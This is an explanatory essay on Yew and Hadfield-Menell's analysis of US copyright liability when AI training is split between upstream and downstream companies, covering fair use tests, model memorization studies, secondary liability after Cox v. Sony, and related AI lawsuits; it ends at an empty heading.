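# Yew and Hadfield-Menell on copyright liability when AI training is split between companies

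## The two versions of the paper and the law they start from

In *Break It Till You Make It* (2023), Rui-Jie Yew and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine how US copyright law applies when companies train AI systems on copyrighted works. Legal scholars have proposed tests that judge such training by what the finished system does, so that the training does not infringe if the system's outputs do not. Yew and Hadfield-Menell argue that this connection between training and outputs no longer holds when one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it to a particular task, and that both companies may then escape liability that a single developer would face.

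### Publication and reception

The paper exists in two versions. The 2023 version, by both authors, is a little over three pages long, excluding references. They presented it at the first workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw), held in Honolulu in July 2023 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It was one of five papers in a spotlight session (ICML, *Spotlight Presentations (5 Papers)*, 2023) scheduled for half an hour (GenLaw, 2023). Hadfield-Menell was also the adviser for Yew's master's degree at MIT, which Yew finished that year with the thesis *A Systems-Level Analysis of Algorithmic Regulation* (2023).

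Yew wrote the 2024 version, *Break It 'Til You Make It*, alone for the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law in Boston. It is nine pages long, with a slightly different title and a different emphasis. In the 2023 version, Yew and Hadfield-Menell worked through an example about a music generator and proposed that developers of general-purpose models should owe duties of care to the creators of works used in training. They gave a few paragraphs to secondary liability (also called indirect liability), which is the responsibility of one party for another's infringement. Yew (2024) made this doctrine central, naming as the main contribution an analysis of past lawsuits over it and of what they suggest about how AI companies may limit their own exposure. Yew ends with strategies against these loopholes and the role of copyright in AI policy. The 2024 abstract doesn't mention duties of care,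 so the 2023 version is the one to cite for them.

Judging by citations, the paper has received little attention. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a long article that follows copyright questions through every stage from training data to output, list the workshop version among several hundred references. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, cite the 2024 version for the general point that fixed legal rules can go out of date as technology changes, not for anything about dividing training between companies. Cooper, Lee and colleagues do not cite the paper in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, but the omission means little because the report covers the round tables from the workshop's second day, not the papers from the first.

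### How developers train a model in stages

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a model on a generic task, such as predicting the next word, using a broad dataset that the developer has often scraped from the web. A language model learns grammar, facts and opinions this way, and an image model learns shapes and objects that it can later combine into scenes. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as legal documents for a system that will summarise them. Deployment then turns the model into something people can use. Lee and colleagues describe a model with no service built around it as an inert artifact, useful only to experts with a lot of computing power.

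According to Cooper and colleagues, lawyers at the GenLaw round tables thought "pre-training" meant preparing data before training begins. This is a serious mistake for copyright, because pre-training is part of training, and normally the part that uses by far the most copyrighted material.

Pre-training is also the expensive stage. In 2023 one training run for a leading model could cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a developer would do it once or a few times. Fine-tuning is much faster because the datasets are smaller, and many companies can afford to repeat it. Yew and Hadfield-Menell infer from this difference in cost that a few rich companies (they cite OpenAI and Microsoft) produce pre-trained models, and a much larger number of smaller companies fine-tune or deploy them. The first group are the upstream developers, and the second are the downstream developers.

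Two things complicate this picture. First, the boundary between the stages is a convention. Cooper and colleagues point out that pre-training and fine-tuning are the same process with different settings, and that a third company may fine-tune a model that a second company has already fine-tuned. A court would therefore learn little from a stage's label and would need to know which company used which works. Second, the downstream company may be unable to tell the court this, since some developers (Meta with its Llama models, for example) let anyone download a model but don't disclose the details of the training data.

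The other complication is that many downstream companies do not fine-tune anything. By 2023, a single general model could handle tasks that had each needed a separate fine-tuned model, and businesses were building products by sending requests to a model that OpenAI or Anthropic hosted. The company that pre-trained the model then also runs it and produces the output, so a rights-holder has a more obvious company to sue. The paper's argument fits best where the upstream company hands over a model, or a component of one, for the downstream company to finish.

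### Infringement and fair use

Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner of a work, including reproducing it, distributing it and making new works derived from it. Direct infringement is doing one of these things without permission. In a typical lawsuit over copying, the owner has to show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to what copyright protects in it. A songwriter who has never heard an existing tune does not infringe by writing the same one. Owners can seldom prove copying by direct evidence, so courts infer it from the defendant's access to the work and the similarity between the two works.

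Yew and Hadfield-Menell rely on this structure. Citing the legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh, they note that liability requires both an act of reproduction and a similar product. The causal process of copying that connects the two creates the liability, and they worry that extra training stages and companies make this process hard to trace.

Only similarity in expression counts. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, but the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* that it can cover a creative selection or arrangement of facts. For computer code, one court developed a three-step test: break the program into its structural components, filter out whatever is not expressive, and compare what remains. Wei and colleagues observe that the border between expression and fact varies by test and medium, and that judges apply the tests inconsistently. Engineers therefore have no formula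 they can program into a system to keep it from copying protected expression.

Fair use excuses some copying that would otherwise infringe. Courts decide it case by case on four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A use that gives the work a new purpose or meaning, which lawyers call "transformative", has a better chance.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel has stronger protection than a table of measurements.
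3. The amount and importance of the part that the defendant used.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court found for a parody because it was transformative and did little harm to the market for the original song. Before anyone proposed a test for AI training, courts already considered how software used its copies, and their decisions often depended on engineering details. Google's image search copied photographs in full but showed users only small, low-resolution thumbnails. That choice was central to the finding of fair use in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* because people used the thumbnails to find pictures, not to enjoy them in place of the originals.

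Yew and Hadfield-Menell describe training as "infringing" or "non-infringing", which leaves an ambiguity that affects their whole argument. A company can avoid liability either because it did not infringe at all or because it infringed on the face of it but has a good fair use defence. Wei and colleagues report general agreement that language model companies take the second route. These companies make and store complete copies of works to train on them, and a complete copy leaves no room for debate about similarity. The dispute is over fair use, a defence that the company has to raise. The upstream developer therefore starts in a weaker position than the word "non-infringing" suggests, since it cannot deny that it made copies and has to justify them.

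Secondary liability is responsibility for an infringement that someone else commits. The Copyright Act contains no explicit basis for it, as *Contributory Copyright Infringement* notes, so courts have developed it through cases such as those on file-sharing networks.

### The tests for training

Yew and Hadfield-Menell start from three articles: one by Benjamin Sobel (2017), one by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey (2020), and J. Quang's *Does Training AI Violate Copyright Law?* (2021). All three contain scholars' proposals, not court rulings. The first US decisions on whether training a generative model is fair use came in 2025, after both versions of the paper had appeared.

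*Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises the position in Sobel's *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017) as being that training is fair use if it does not result in an expressive model. In later comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, Sobel divided AI applications into "non-expressive" uses, which he considered clearly fair, and "market-encroaching" uses, which he thought existing law did not adequately address. The second category relates to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. A system that generates songs may compete with the songs it was trained on, unlike one that sorts songs into genres.

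Lemley and Casey (2020), in *Fair Learning*, look instead at why the defendant copied. They argue that copyright should permit copying for non-expressive purposes, and that under the first two factors a court should consider whether the defendant wanted the author's expression or only the ideas, facts or functions in the work. In their example, a developer who wants a system to recognise stop signs has no interest in a photographer's lighting or composition, but has to copy the whole photograph to get the sign. They apply this reasoning to most machine learning, including systems that generate ordinary language, which they say need people's writing only to learn how words follow one another.

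In the workshop paper, Yew and Hadfield-Menell cite Quang's article alongside the other two but do not discuss it separately. They treat all three as relying on a close relationship between training and deployment, so that training does not infringe if the outputs do not.

That reading fits Sobel better than it fits Lemley and Casey. A test based on the kind of model or its effect on a market can't be applied until somebody knows what the system is for, but a test based on the copier's purpose can be, at least sometimes, because a company that pre-trains a model has its own purpose of learning general patterns. Henderson and colleagues, who include Lemley, go further. They describe the Lemley and Casey position as holding that training is generally fair use because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are themselves transformative, so liability would generally not pass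 to the model's creator. On that view, splitting the training would gain the upstream developer little, because it is mostly safe either way. The loophole that Yew and Hadfield-Menell describe is widest under a test like Sobel's.

A test based on application is meant to treat two models differently even when the developer makes the same copies to train both. Suppose a developer uses one collection of commercial recordings to train a model that names a recording's genre and another that composes melodies. The genre classifier returns a label such as "pop", which is a fact about the recording and contains none of its melody, so the use is non-expressive and the training passes the test. The composing model returns music that could resemble a song in the collection and take listeners away from it, so the use is expressive and the training may infringe. The recordings were just as necessary for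 training the classifier, but Yew and Hadfield-Menell accept that copyright may offer musicians no compensation for non-expressive uses, because it protects expression and not usefulness as data.

Both systems can be built from one pre-trained model. Yew and Hadfield-Menell's example is MusicBERT, a music model that Zeng and colleagues published in 2021 and showed could be fine-tuned for several tasks. Yew and Hadfield-Menell class melody completion as expressive, and genre classification, style classification and accompaniment suggestion as non-expressive. The last classification is debatable because an accompaniment is also music, which suggests that the line could be hard to draw even when the application is known. The company that pre-trains a model copies the recordings before anyone has chosen between a genre classifier and a composing system, and a different company may make that choice.

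## How dividing training between two companies weakens a direct claim

### The Ariana Grande example

Yew and Hadfield-Menell begin with a case in which one company does all the training. It pre-trains a music model on a large set of recordings, including Ariana Grande's catalogue, then fine-tunes it for melody completion using examples of good and bad ways to continue a tune. None of these examples comes from Grande, and the company's lawyers may have insisted on public-domain music at this stage. After release, the system produces a melody very close to Grande's "Thank U, Next". The melody goes viral, and a lawsuit follows.

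Yew and Hadfield-Menell think this developer could quite plausibly lose. The system has an expressive purpose, its output could compete with the original song, and the model may have memorized protected parts of Grande's recordings and used them to complete the melody.

They then divide the same work between two companies. Company A pre-trains an "embedding" model on the recordings. This model turns a song into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its features. Company B adds a generative layer on top of these vectors and trains it on a small set of public-domain examples of good and bad completions. The finished system and its output are the same as before.

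Both companies now appear to have a good defence against direct infringement. Company A can argue that it analysed the building blocks of music in a generic dataset and produced only numbers, which hardly looks like copying an artist's expression. Company B can argue that it used only public-domain music, which taught the system general facts about how melodies continue. Company B's staff may never have listened to Grande. Yew and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the proposed tests may make pre-training the most defensible stage, even though it is the only one that uses copyrighted data. The engineering is identical in both versions, so the result in court would then depend on how the companies divided the work.

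### Melody completion in MusicBERT

Yew and Hadfield-Menell take the fine-tuning step from MusicBERT, which was built to understand music, not compose it. In MusicBERT's melody completion task, the model receives a phrase and a set of candidate continuations, and ranks the candidates by how well they fit. Examples of good and bad completions suit this task because they teach a model to judge a continuation, but they would not be enough to teach it to write one.

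This is a problem for the illustration, because a ranking system can return "Thank U, Next" only if somebody has put the song among the candidates. If Company B's candidates are all in the public domain, the system cannot produce the infringing output. If they include the song, Company B has its own copy and can no longer say it used only public-domain music. The contrast with supposedly non-expressive accompaniment suggestion is also harder to defend, because that is a ranking task in MusicBERT too.

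The example could work with a different model. Yew and Hadfield-Menell also cite MusicLM, which generates music from text descriptions. Even MusicBERT could memorize parts of songs, because its pre-training hides information about the notes, bar by bar, and trains the model to restore it. But Company B's layer would still have to turn Company A's vectors back into notes, and it's unclear whether a few public-domain examples could teach it to do so for a song that isn't among them. Yew and Hadfield-Menell didn't test this, and the closest evidence is about books.

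### Fine-tuning that brings back memorized books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three large language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) to expand plot summaries into prose, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then tested how much the models reproduced of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, covering 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors across all experiments. Their main measure is the percentage of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words matching the model's output, counting everything the model generated for that book.

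Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books alone, the three models averaged 48.5% on 51 books by 32 other authors, and their longest word-for-word runs exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on other randomly chosen authors gave similar results.

The average overstates how complete the recall was, because it counts runs as short as five words. In the Murakami experiment, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of fifty or more. Even text the models generated for an unrelated book matched about 11% of a given book. The evidence is much stronger for some famous titles. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than fifty words. Recall generally rose with a book's popularity, so if the same is true of music, a hit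 by Grande would be among the works most at risk.

In one condition close to Company B's position, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models reproduced about as much of Atwood's novel as they had after fine-tuning on Murakami. When the researchers fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead, recall rose only slightly and long runs almost disappeared. They infer that fine-tuning on text that was in the pre-training data, as Woolf's almost certainly was, restores access to other text from that data. This comparison used a single test book, and the developers don't disclose their full training data, so the explanation is less certain than the recall. If it is right, Company B gains little protection by choosing public-domain works, since pre-training datasets are likely to contain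 well-known old books.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published both as a pre-trained model and in a version it later trained to follow instructions. The pre-trained model reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. The later training cut the figures to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The books were therefore in the model from the upstream stage, and the upstream company's later training had mostly hidden them.

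These results support the premise of the Grande example better than MusicBERT does, because they show that a downstream company can get a model to reproduce a work the company never possessed. But the results concern language models that could already write, while Company A's model produces only vectors. The researchers also gave the models detailed summaries of the passages they were looking for, whereas someone using a melody completer might enter only a few notes. The overlap between summary and passage did not, however, predict how much a model recalled. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the developers' own services. In that arrangement, the upstream company still runs the model, and Company B may never receive a copy.

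### What each company would have to defend

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying during training, in the model itself and in the output. Company A's argument that it produced only vectors addresses copying in the model, so it still needs fair use to excuse the copies it made during training. The split helps with that defence because Company A can describe its purpose as general and leave the product that competes with Grande to Company B. Some US judges have accepted fair use defences for training generative models, but they were not ruling on this division of work.

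Company B's ignorance is not in itself a defence to direct infringement. Yew and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that lawmakers and scholars treat infringement as strict liability, so the copyright owner doesn't have to prove knowledge or carelessness. (Some scholars reply that fair use involves so many judgements that infringement is more like negligence in practice.) Company B would have to show that the melody did not come from Grande's song at all, which is difficult when its product includes a model trained on the song. Human composers have lost on similar facts. In 1976 a US court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although it accepted that he had copied the earlier song subconsciously.

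Company B may do better by arguing that the user made the copy. In *CoStar v. LoopNet*, a US appeals court held that owning a machine that others use to make illegal copies is not enough for direct liability. Haviv and colleagues cite it and stress that the user starts the generation, chooses the prompt and may supply much of the information. The argument would be fairly strong if a user entered half of Ariana Grande's "Thank U, Next" and asked for the rest, but much weaker if the user entered their own tune and the system supplied Grande's.

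Company B might also face a claim that does not depend on any output. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that if a model contains a copy of a work, making the model is direct infringement, and so is making another copy of the model, for example by downloading it to a company's server. Fair use might still excuse either act. On this view, dividing training adds a possible infringer, because Company B reproduces Grande's song when it downloads Company A's model.

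### Whether a model is a copy

Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, either directly or with a machine. The format doesn't matter, so a digital file of a film is still a copy of the film.

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann apply this definition to models in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025). They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model. In their view, such a model can itself be a copy in the legal sense, because the work can be extracted only if the model encodes it.

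Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a narrower, functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a particular work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. Llama 3.1 70B consistently generates nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book with little prompting, so a court would probably find a copy. They could not get any significant part of the novel *Sandman Slim* from the models they tested, even after thousands of attempts, and they think those models contain no copy of it. The hard cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the model contains such a work, it is difficult to explain why it doesn't also contain the hundreds of other texts it generated from the same prompt. Lemley and Cooper call the functional approach unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley has represented defendants in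 several AI copyright cases, although he had no clients when they published the article.

Haviv and colleagues argue that being able to reconstruct a text from a model doesn't show that the model contains a copy of it. Researchers who extract text often start with a passage from the same book, so they rely on prior knowledge of the work. Ordinary software reproduces a PDF exactly, while extraction is unreliable and takes deliberate effort. They argue that an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has is not legally a copy, even though it contains all the information in the original. They compare extraction to research that reconstructs images from brain scans, which doesn't show that the brain contains a copy of the picture. They want courts and researchers to look at the model's outputs instead.

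Lemley and Cooper answer that training puts memorized text in the model, and a prompt only affects whether that text becomes visible. Careful experiments rule out the prompt as the source of the text. They argue that the comparison with brain scans also fails, because a separate system produces the picture from the scan, whereas a language model generates the text itself. This seems right about where the text comes from, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The two sides are closer on that question than they appear, since both give weight to how easily someone can retrieve the work.

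Company A's model is awkward for both sides because it needs a separate system to turn its numbers into something recognisable. Company B's layer might only display what is already there, as a PDF reader does, or it might contribute most of the melody. Company B's use of public-domain music works against Company A. If neither Company B's examples nor the user's prompt contained Grande's melody, and the resemblance is too close for chance, the melody must have come from Company A's model. Company A could reply that retrieval is not straightforward if another company first has to train a new layer. Lemley and Cooper make a related objection to the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They point out that fine-tuning changes the model, so the result doesn't describe the version that the public uses. This objection is weaker against the Llama results, because the pre-trained model reproduced the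 books before anyone fine-tuned it on novels.

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether an AI model contained copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. The court observed that a single training image has only a limited effect on the model. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue. A Munich court held that OpenAI's model did contain copies of song lyrics, and that decision is also under appeal. The courts considered different laws, media and evidence, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, think the London court might well have found infringement if the evidence had shown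 copies in the model. A developer could then face liability wherever it distributes a model, even if it trained the model in a country that permits such training.

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work that it has memorized. They have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original, so Grande would need evidence that the model retained something recognizable from her recordings, not just proof that Company A used them.

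### Andersen v. Stability AI

Yew and Hadfield-Menell cite *Andersen v. Stability AI* as an example of litigation over generative AI. Artists filed the lawsuit in January 2023, and it was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Several of the companies involved worked with one model. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which Runway helped develop, and DeviantArt, an art-sharing website, built its DreamUp generator on the model. Midjourney runs its own image service.

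DeviantArt's position is closest to Company B's, though Stable Diffusion could already generate images when DeviantArt adopted it. In 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed the claim that the model was a derivative work. The artists then amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their images, and in 2024 he allowed copyright claims to continue. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the artists are now pursuing copyright claims against all four companies and claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Dividing the work has therefore not kept any of the four out of the case, but allowing a claim to continue means only that the allegations, if true, could support liability.

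Orrick has not yet ruled on the evidence. On September 28, 2026, he postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to September 29, 2027. He said he did not expect to grant further extensions, and he has not set a trial date.

EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, is suing a similar group of companies in another case: Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download. According to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, EVOX accuses each of Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on its photographs. In October 2026, all three asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).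 A single company that had done all the work could make the same three arguments.

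## Whether the upstream company can be held responsible for a later infringement

Grande's other option is to hold Company A responsible for what Company B or its customers did. This claim can succeed even if fair use excuses Company A's own copying, but somebody else must have infringed directly, so it fails if the customer's melody is lawful. Grande must also show a legally recognised connection between Company A and the infringement. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled out the connection that plaintiffs in AI cases had usually relied on.

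### Contributory and vicarious liability

US courts recognise two forms of secondary liability. One of these, contributory liability, concerns what the defendant did to bring about the infringement. Before 2026, courts generally imposed it on anyone who knew of the infringing activity and encouraged it (which lawyers call "inducement"), caused it or materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces this rule to a 1971 appeals court decision.

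To be vicariously liable, a defendant must have the right and ability to supervise the infringer and must profit directly from the infringement, but doesn't have to know about it. Courts have used this doctrine against the owner of a venue where musicians gave infringing performances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

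The Supreme Court first found contributory infringement in 1911, in a case about a film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company had a writer read the novel and describe scenes from it, then filmed the scenes and sold the films to middlemen. The Court assumed that the films were lawful and that only showing them to audiences infringed. It still held Kalem liable because the company had advertised the films for that use.

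### Sony, Napster and Grokster

Yew and Hadfield-Menell compare AI developers with the companies behind file-sharing software, whose lawyers relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about video recorders. Universal and Disney had argued that Sony was liable for selling the Betamax because customers used it to copy television programmes. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, borrowing a rule from patent law under which selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Recording a programme to watch later was such a use, because some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, did not object to it, and because the Court held that it was fair use even without the owner's consent.

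Sony's involvement ended when it sold the machine, but Napster stayed involved. Ochoa explains that Napster's software added the names of the music files on each user's computer to a central index, and that the files passed directly from one user to another. Napster never stored the music, but it could search the index for infringing files and bar the people who shared them. In 2001 an appeals court held that Napster could be contributorily liable if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files and failed to act, and vicariously liable if it failed to use its power to police the system. Napster could not comply with the resulting court order, so it shut down.

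Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, had no central index. Grokster's software spread the index across "supernodes", and StreamCast's passed each search from one computer to the next. The companies could not control how people used the software after distributing it. The redesign succeeded in the appeals court, which held that distributing the software was lawful under the Betamax decision even though people mainly used it to infringe.

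The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005 because of other evidence of the companies' intent. They had advertised to people who used infringing services, had not added filters, and had a business model that depended on heavy use. A jury could find from this that they had induced infringement. But the Court said that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself. A company that distributed the same software without promoting infringement might have escaped liability, so giving up control was still useful to a company that was careful about its marketing.

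### How far the comparison with AI goes

Yew and Hadfield-Menell note that dividing a technological supply chain made secondary liability difficult to apply in the file-sharing cases. They expect developers of pre-trained models to combine technical and organisational choices in a similar way. Developers could divide the work further by having other companies collect and label the training data, and may then hold less evidence that they had access to a particular song.

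The comparison with Grokster is closest for models that anyone can download, because a company that publishes a model's weights has given up most of its control over users, as Grokster had. A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse requests and close accounts, much as Napster could bar users.

Yew and Hadfield-Menell also note that AI developers use copyrighted works to build their products, whereas Napster and Grokster did not need anyone's songs to write their software. This difference gives Grande a direct claim against Company A that a record label could not have made against Grokster, but it helps less with a secondary claim. Training on her recordings shows that Company A had them, and perhaps that it should have foreseen some copying, but not that it wanted anyone to reproduce them. The *Ben-Hur* case is a better precedent than Napster here because Kalem also made its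 product from the work in question, but the Court relied on Kalem's advertising, not on its use of the novel.

### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music copyright owners used the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox issued warnings and suspended accounts. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its system had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

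A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged subscribers a flat fee and so did not profit directly from their infringement. It upheld the contributory claim because Cox had kept supplying its service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

All nine justices agreed that this was wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

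- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, even if the provider does little to stop them. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting intent to these two kinds of proof. She argued that the earlier decisions had allowed other common-law rules, such as liability for aiding and abetting. Under that rule, a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that a wrong is substantially certain to follow. Cox knew which connections were involved but not who was using them, so Sotomayor would not have inferred intent.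 She also warned that under the majority's rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another provider had cut him off for piracy.

### What Grande would have to prove

Under the old rule, Grande would have had a realistic claim against Company A. The model was a material contribution because Company B built its system on it, so the dispute would have been over what Company A knew. The *Napster* court required knowledge of specific files, but Judge Sidney Stein in New York accepted less at an early stage of the lawsuits against OpenAI. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he pointed to more than 100 pages of sample outputs and to allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. He later applied a standard that also covers constructive knowledge (what a company should have known), according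 to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). On that approach, Company A might have been liable if it kept supplying the model after reports that the model reproduced songs.

Since *Cox*, Grande would have to prove inducement or tailoring. She seems to have almost no chance of proving that a general-purpose music model was tailored to infringement, because genre classification alone is probably a substantial lawful use. The model's generality, which makes Company A's training hard to judge under the scholars' fair use tests, helps the company here too. To prove inducement, Grande would have to show specific acts, such as Company A promoting the model to Company B as a way to produce songs like hers. A company that publishes a model with neutral technical documentation is probably safe. *Cox* has therefore made the loophole wider than it was when Yew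 and Hadfield-Menell described it in 2023.

Sotomayor's approach would help Grande only in some versions of the example. If Company B is the direct infringer, Company A, unlike Cox, may know exactly who is infringing. If the infringers are Company B's customers, Company B is more like the middlemen in another case she discusses, where gun manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control. The manufacturers did not know which dealers were supplying criminals, and the Court found them not liable for aiding those sales.

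Vicarious liability may now be more useful to copyright owners, at least against companies that host their models. If Company A runs the model and charges for each request, it has some power to stop infringement and may earn money from it. A fee for each request is better evidence of direct profit than Cox's flat fee, although under Grande the copyright owner would still have to show that infringement attracted customers or revenue. If Company A gives the weights away, it has little control and no obvious direct profit. The upstream company therefore gains a legal advantage by giving up control, as file-sharing companies did to some extent.

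### AI cases after Cox

Copyright owners soon began dropping claims. The *New York Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, and the music publisher Concord its secondary claims against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The *Times* tried instead to add a claim against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train OpenAI's models. That claim would have tested whether a supplier even further upstream than Company A could be liable. Judge Stein refused to allow it because the newspaper had not shown good cause for the amendment, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He therefore did not decide whether the theory was sound.

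In May 2026 a judge allowed a contributory infringement claim to continue against NVIDIA, which helps others train AI models, on both of the theories that remain after *Cox*. The authors suing NVIDIA allege that it gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that included about 196,640 books. NVIDIA (2026) argued that its NeMo Megatron Framework was a general-purpose platform with substantial lawful uses, and that nobody had accused it of promoting infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the judge held that advertising is only one example of inducement, and that distributing code to download the files could be another. He also considered the scripts separately from the framework. The authors alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, which would make them a tailored service.

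This gives copyright owners a way around the argument that a platform has many uses, but it may not help much against Company A. A script that fetches a particular dataset is easy to separate from the rest of a toolkit, but it is harder to isolate the part of a music model that can reproduce "Thank U, Next" and argue that this part has no lawful use. The alleged infringements also differ. NVIDIA's customers would have copied the books as training data, while Grande's complaint concerns a melody in a finished system's output. The judge dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to amend it, because the plaintiffs had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books.

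Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, used AI-generated images of the studios' characters to promote the service. The court found this sufficient to allege inducement and let the claim proceed.

Midjourney is now trying to have a similar claim thrown out. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on their contributory claim, arguing that no evidence showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight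 AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They also said that their complaints contained many allegations of intent, and that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious theory in its motion (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney answered that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, and that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties.

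The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the motion yet, and the rest of the case is continuing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. A ruling would clarify how much encouragement counts as inducement. But Midjourney both trains its models and serves the public, and an upstream company that never deals with users would leave much less evidence of encouragement.

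*Andersen v. Stability AI* is closer to Company A's position, because other companies built products on Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let claims proceed that Stability AI and Runway had induced infringement, as Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) reports. He said it was plausible that the model "was created to facilitate that infringement by design", according to The Art Newspaper (2024). That reasoning is weaker after *Cox*, because a court can infer intent from a product's design alone only if the product has no substantial lawful use, which would be hard to show for a general image generator.

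Lower courts may still interpret *Cox* in copyright holders' favor. Six days after the decision, a California court let a photographer's copyright claims against Twitter continue because the company had allegedly ignored more than 100 takedown notices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the court distinguished the case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the *Cox* majority's statement that knowledge and inaction are not enough. If other courts follow it, however, Grande could strengthen her position by notifying Company A about the melody. The Congressional Research Service also raises the option of Congress settling the matter by writing a standard for secondary liability into the Copyright Act.

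### Yew's later work on avoision

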